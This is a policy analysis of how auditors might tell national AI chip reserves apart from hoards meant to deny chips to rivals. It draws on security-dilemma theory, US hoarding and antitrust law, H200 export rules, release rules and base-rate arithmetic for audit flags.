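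Diplomats between the world wars argued about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could still recognise the clear cases on either side, even without a fine line between them. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. A fixed fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through fortifications. But he conceded that many weapons, including most warships and land-based nuclear missiles, serve both purposes.

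When weapons could serve either attack or defence, governments often judge intent by quantity. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming only for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. His suspicion was justified, but Jervis warned that such inferences can easily be wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look and so mistake another country's fear for aggression.

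AI chips, like land-based missiles and unlike forts, can serve either purpose. A B300 bought for a hospital reserve is identical to one bought to deny chips to a rival, and its owner can change its use in an afternoon. Still, Jervis's cases suggest that a holder can choose an arrangement that suits only one purpose. He thought that missiles on submarines were useful for retaliation but not for destroying the other side's submarines, so each side could build them without threatening the other's ability to strike back. No chip is limited in this way, but a government could keep only spares that match its installed machines, or let an independent body decide when to release the stock.

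Montgomery (2006) is less hopeful about such signals. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, he argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, every kind of state buys defensive weapons, so buying them proves little and only a large concession is convincing. Release rules could have the same problem. Once they became customary, a hoarder would adopt a vague one, and only a rule that made the holder give up control over its chips would reassure anyone.

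Even a successful audit of a reserve's purpose would not stay valid for long, because a new government can turn the reserve into a hoard without changing the stock itself. An audit of how the reserve operates is easier and stays valid longer, because it relies on rules and contracts that auditors can read and that governments usually have to change in public. Auditors probably can't prove motive from a stock alone, but they can collect evidence of it and can often establish what the stock's rules allow.

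### How American law handles hoarding

American law on hoarding depends little on whether someone meant to deprive others. The U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, a section of the Defense Production Act, forbids people to accumulate designated materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption" or to resell them above the prevailing market price. The president may designate materials that are scarce or whose supply would be threatened by accumulation, and must publish each designation. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the president delegated this power over medical supplies to the health secretary.

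The law treats hoarding largely as a matter of how much a company holds compared with what it needs. A company that bought 50,000 chips to keep them from a competitor would probably be within its reasonable demands if it ran all of them. A company that panicked and bought twice what it could install would exceed its reasonable demands, even if it meant no harm to anyone. A wilful violation carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000 (less than half the reported price of one H200), or both.

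Competition law deals with buyers who try to ruin their rivals. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 2007, the sawmill Ross-Simmons accused a larger competitor, Weyerhaeuser, of driving it out of business by bidding up the price of logs. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Suits*, the evidence at trial was that Weyerhaeuser bought a dominant share of the logs, and that log prices rose while Weyerhaeuser's profits fell. The jury awarded $26 million, which the court tripled to $79 million.

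An appeals court upheld the verdict. Under its test, a jury could find against a company that had bought more inputs "than it needed" or paid more "than necessary" in order to keep them from a rival, as Weyerhaeuser described the test in its petition to the Supreme Court. All the justices rejected this test as too loose. High bids and large purchases are also what an honest, expanding company makes. The Court required a plaintiff to prove two things instead:

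- the buyer's bidding pushed its own costs above what it earned from its products
- the buyer had a dangerous probability of later recovering those losses, by using its power over the market to buy inputs cheaply

Ross-Simmons admitted that it had not met this standard, and it lost its verdict. Evidence of a large share of purchases, rising prices and a buyer acting against its short-term interest had persuaded the jury, and a chip auditor could collect much the same kind of evidence.

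The Court's standard fits companies better than governments, because a state that wants to hold back a rival's AI industry may not expect to get its money back. An auditor could still adapt the standard by asking whether a purchase would make sense if it left nobody else short. A purchase is suspect if the government has no buildings to run the chips in, no spares programme for them and no plan to release them. But a rich government could buy useful chips at normal prices partly to deny them to others, and this test would not detect that motive.

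A current case about memory chips shows how much the details matter. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused on 14 November to dismiss a claim that the three companies secretly agreed to restrict the supply of ordinary memory. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of similar claims against the same companies about the years 2016 to 2018. The newer complaint alleges conduct that is harder to explain as independent decisions, such as signing long-term contracts for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while refusing to sign them for ordinary memory. The ruling lets the case continue but does not find that the companies broke the law.

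### The American test for H200 sales

The United States already applies a test of denial by effect, though to exports and not to reserves. It appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China. An exporter has to certify, with supporting data, that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order for its advanced chips from a customer who will use them in the United States
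- the order will not take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States
- the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips sold to China will not exceed half the TPP of the same product shipped to American users since its launch

The rule provides for routine checks on these statements "using any methods it deems appropriate" but doesn't set out a way to measure diversion. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, March 2026) offers one, which separates chips already in stock from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

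A sale from existing stock diverts chips if at least one American customer would have bought them at the price offered to China. IFP found only weak public evidence of this. China was reportedly paying $27,000 for an H200, while American online prices were between $30,000 and $34,000. But large American buyers negotiate discounts and may have been able to pay less than China. Worldwide sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Yet the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to about $4.00 an hour over 2025, so there was still demand for the chips. Only private order books would show whether American customers would have bought them at China's price.

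For new production, IFP says that a sale diverts capacity if three conditions all hold:

- Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
- That input is in short supply.
- Without the Chinese order, the input would have gone into chips for American customers.

IFP concluded that all three very probably held in 2026. The H200 shares memory, packaging or factory equipment with every leading American AI chip, and the suppliers had sold out. Nvidia had switched capacity from H200s to its newest chips when Chinese sales stalled. IFP therefore judged that making roughly 250,000 H200s between January and early March had probably reduced the supply of better chips to American customers.

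The size of the loss follows from the memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

At 2.27 H100-equivalents (H100e) each, those B200s would supply about 170,000 H100e, so American users would lose 1.7 times the 100,000 H100e that China would gain. This is a maximum because it assumes that memory makers could not produce any extra stacks and that every stack would otherwise have gone into a B200.

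IFP also estimated that the 50 percent limit would allow Nvidia and AMD together to export about 817,000 chips, and at most around a million. By 11 May the Bureau had approved 879,868, which is above IFP's main estimate but below its maximum. That doesn't show a breach, since the limit applies to exports and hardly any chips had shipped. Compliance depends heavily on how many H200s the companies have sold for use in the United States, which only they know.

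Much of the evidence for the other conditions is private too. IFP lists questions for licence applicants about their inventory, the price and delivery date of each order, and how delivery times have changed over two years. Applicants cannot know what TSMC would do with spare capacity, so officials would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers as well. IFP suggests that an unanswered question could count against approval.

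Outsiders can make a partial check using Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, which estimates how much of the world's advanced logic wafers, packaging and HBM went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each quarter in 2024 and 2025. Epoch built it partly with the H200 condition in mind. It attributes components to chip designers, so an analyst still has to work out which countries each designer's customers were in.

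Officials could apply the same method to a government's order for a reserve. In 2026 nearly any large order for new chips would fail the test, because the whole industry shares the scarce inputs. Orders for South Korea's reserve, Microsoft's next data centre and a hoarder's warehouse would all count as crowding others out. The method measures only what others lose, so officials can't use it to work out why the buyer ordered. It is more useful for deciding when and what to buy. A government that wanted to build a reserve without harming anyone could have looked first at the roughly 950,000 H200s that IFP thought Nvidia might have in stock in March, which few other buyers seemed to want at the going price.

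### Signs of purpose

A crowding-out test covers only a stock's effect, so auditors have to look for evidence of purpose in its other features. The most obvious is its size relative to the holder's declared need. This comparison is most informative when someone other than the buyer has set the need in advance. A State Department memo on the 1939 US strategic materials law explains that the secretaries of war, the navy and the interior decided the quantities jointly with representatives of three other departments, while the Treasury did the buying. For AI chips, auditors can similarly compare the number of spares with the number of failures. A country that loses 5,000 chips a year to failures would take ten years to use 50,000 spares, which would be obsolete by then.

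An honest declaration of need can also be very large. IFP reports that Google expects to have to double its computing capacity every six months. A government agency that planned on the same basis could justify almost any purchase, and a hoarder could use the same calculation. A surplus does not prove bad intent either. India, for instance, has surplus rice mainly because it guarantees farmers a price.

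A buyer's share of new supply measures the pressure it puts on other buyers. The Foreign Economic Administration wrote that the Allies had "virtually succeeded in cornering the market" in woollen goods in Spain, Turkey and Portugal. But the biggest users of AI chips also buy the most. According to IFP, Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's expected advanced packaging for 2026, presumably because it sells most of the world's AI chips. So an auditor should compare a buyer's share of purchases with its share of use.

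A buyer with a small share of the market can still harm a rival by buying up a part the rival depends on. Someone who bought the remaining HBM2E, the older memory in Huawei's 910C, could hurt Huawei badly while hardly affecting total memory sales. If the buyer made no chips that needed HBM2E, the purchase would be much stronger evidence of intent to deny access than a far larger order for B300s.

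The timing of an order exposed another German scheme. An American exporter received a rush order from South America for a type of needle that had never been popular there. Investigators found that a bombing raid had just destroyed a German factory that made that type. A chip purchase deserves the same attention if it closely follows a rival's announcement of a new data centre programme or a fault at the rival's main supplier.

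However, buyers who fear a shortage also rush. CNAS describes how carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic and could not get them back when demand recovered. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars, and the industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. A government that buys early in a shortage may be trying to avoid the same mistake, while one that is hoarding to deny others access could spread its orders over several years instead of rushing.

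Idle chips may be a hoard, but they may also be an emergency reserve, or their owner may lack electricity or a permit. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were idle because Beijing had not let them in. Idleness looks suspicious because the owner gives up so much revenue. At $4 an hour, an H200 could earn up to $35,000 in a year, before the cost of power and servers, which is more than the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were paying for one. Hoarders can also keep their chips busy with work of little value, which uses some electricity but defeats any audit that relies on power meters.

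Exclusivity clauses are better evidence of intent to deny access, because a buyer who only wants chips for itself has no need to stop the seller from supplying others. In 1941 the United States sought an agreement to buy all of Colombia's platinum, as the State Department's *Efforts of the United States to conclude a preclusive agreement* records. The wartime agreement with Sweden restricted the seller directly, cutting its ball bearing shipments to Germany to less than half of the previous year's.

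In a supply contract, a clause that gives a government first claim on 10,000 chips secures its own supply, while a clause that forbids the maker to sell 10,000 chips to a named country does nothing for the buyer's emergencies. Some exclusive contracts have ordinary reasons, such as the security rules that keep other customers off the American intelligence agencies' cloud servers. A buyer can also deny chips to others without a clause restricting sales, by reserving a factory's whole output for years.

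A published release rule, with a record of releases, is probably the best evidence that a stock is a reserve, because a holder that follows the rule gives up the power to withhold. The rule binds nobody if a minister alone decides what counts as an emergency. If it serves only domestic users, foreign buyers will get nothing in a shortage, which to them looks the same as denial. The record can also mislead. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) have released oil together only six times since 1974, so a genuine compute reserve could go many years without a release. A hoarder could also build a good record by releasing chips that are too old to matter.

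### Two stocks of 10,000 chips

Suppose countries A and B each store 10,000 B300s, equivalent to 25,000 H100s. They bought the chips from the same supplier in the same month at the same price, and neither runs them. An inspector would write the same report on both. The two purchases also affected other buyers equally, because each took the same number of chips off the market.

Under Country A's law, if the average delivery time for new AI chips exceeds 12 months for two months in a row, an independent agency must offer 2,000 chips a month, at the price the government paid, to any hospital, university or company in A or in four allied countries. Buyers can sue if the agency refuses. Country B's law says that the defence minister may release chips "when the national interest requires it".

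Then deliveries slow down and the 12-month limit passes.

| Months since the limit was passed for two months in a row | Chips left in A | Chips left in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000, unless the minister decides otherwise |

An auditor could have learned from the two laws that the stocks worked differently from the day the governments bought them, but not why B bought its chips. B's minister may have meant well and left the details for later, and A's government may have passed its law to make a hostile purchase look respectable. But A's motive matters much less, because A's agency has to sell the chips in a shortage whatever the government intended.

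A rival that is not one of A's four allies gets nothing from either country. It might reasonably call both stocks hoards, while A's hospitals and allies would call A's a reserve. Auditors therefore have to record who, if anyone, can claim the chips. They should also check how easily A could repeal the law. If its parliament can do so overnight, the rule depends on the current government choosing to keep it. Requiring six months' notice would make the rule stronger, because A would have emptied its warehouse before a repeal could take effect.

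### How often a flag is right

An audit office that had to watch many stocks would probably combine the signs into a score and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose one stock in five is really a hoard, and the office flags 80 percent of hoards but also, by mistake, 20 percent of reserves. That sounds like a fairly good test. With 100 stocks, it works out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
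|---|---|---|---|
| Hoards | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Reserves | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Half of the 32 flagged stocks are reserves, so a flag is right only half the time. The test errs on a small fraction of reserves, but there are four times as many reserves as hoards. The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

(h × t) ÷ [h × t + (1 − h) × f]

where *h* is the share of stocks that are hoards, *t* is the share of hoards that the office flags, and *f* is the share of reserves that it flags by mistake. If only one stock in 20 were a hoard, a flag from the same test would be right 17 percent of the time. If half were hoards, it would be right 80 percent of the time. With one hoard in five, the office would have to cut its mistakes to about 1 percent of reserves before 95 percent of its flags were right.

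All of these shares are invented, and nobody has measured real ones. Few countries hold compute reserves and none admits to hoarding, so there are no known cases to try a test on. Hoarders would also learn what the office looks for. If they disguised their stocks well enough that the office flagged only 40 percent of the hoards, two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

The absence of a flag is more informative. Only four of the 68 stocks that the office passes are hoards, or about 6 percent, down from 20 percent before the audit. A government with a genuine reserve therefore gains something by letting auditors in.

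A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the office applied another test of the same quality to the 32 flagged stocks, it would flag about 13 of the hoards and three of the reserves, so four flags in five would be right. But most of the signs are not independent. In a shortage, an honest government buys more than usual, buys faster and takes a larger share of supply, so three suspicious signs may have a single innocent cause. Release rules and purchasing files depend much less on the state of the market, so the office would learn more by asking a flagged government for those than by adding another measure of how much it had bought.
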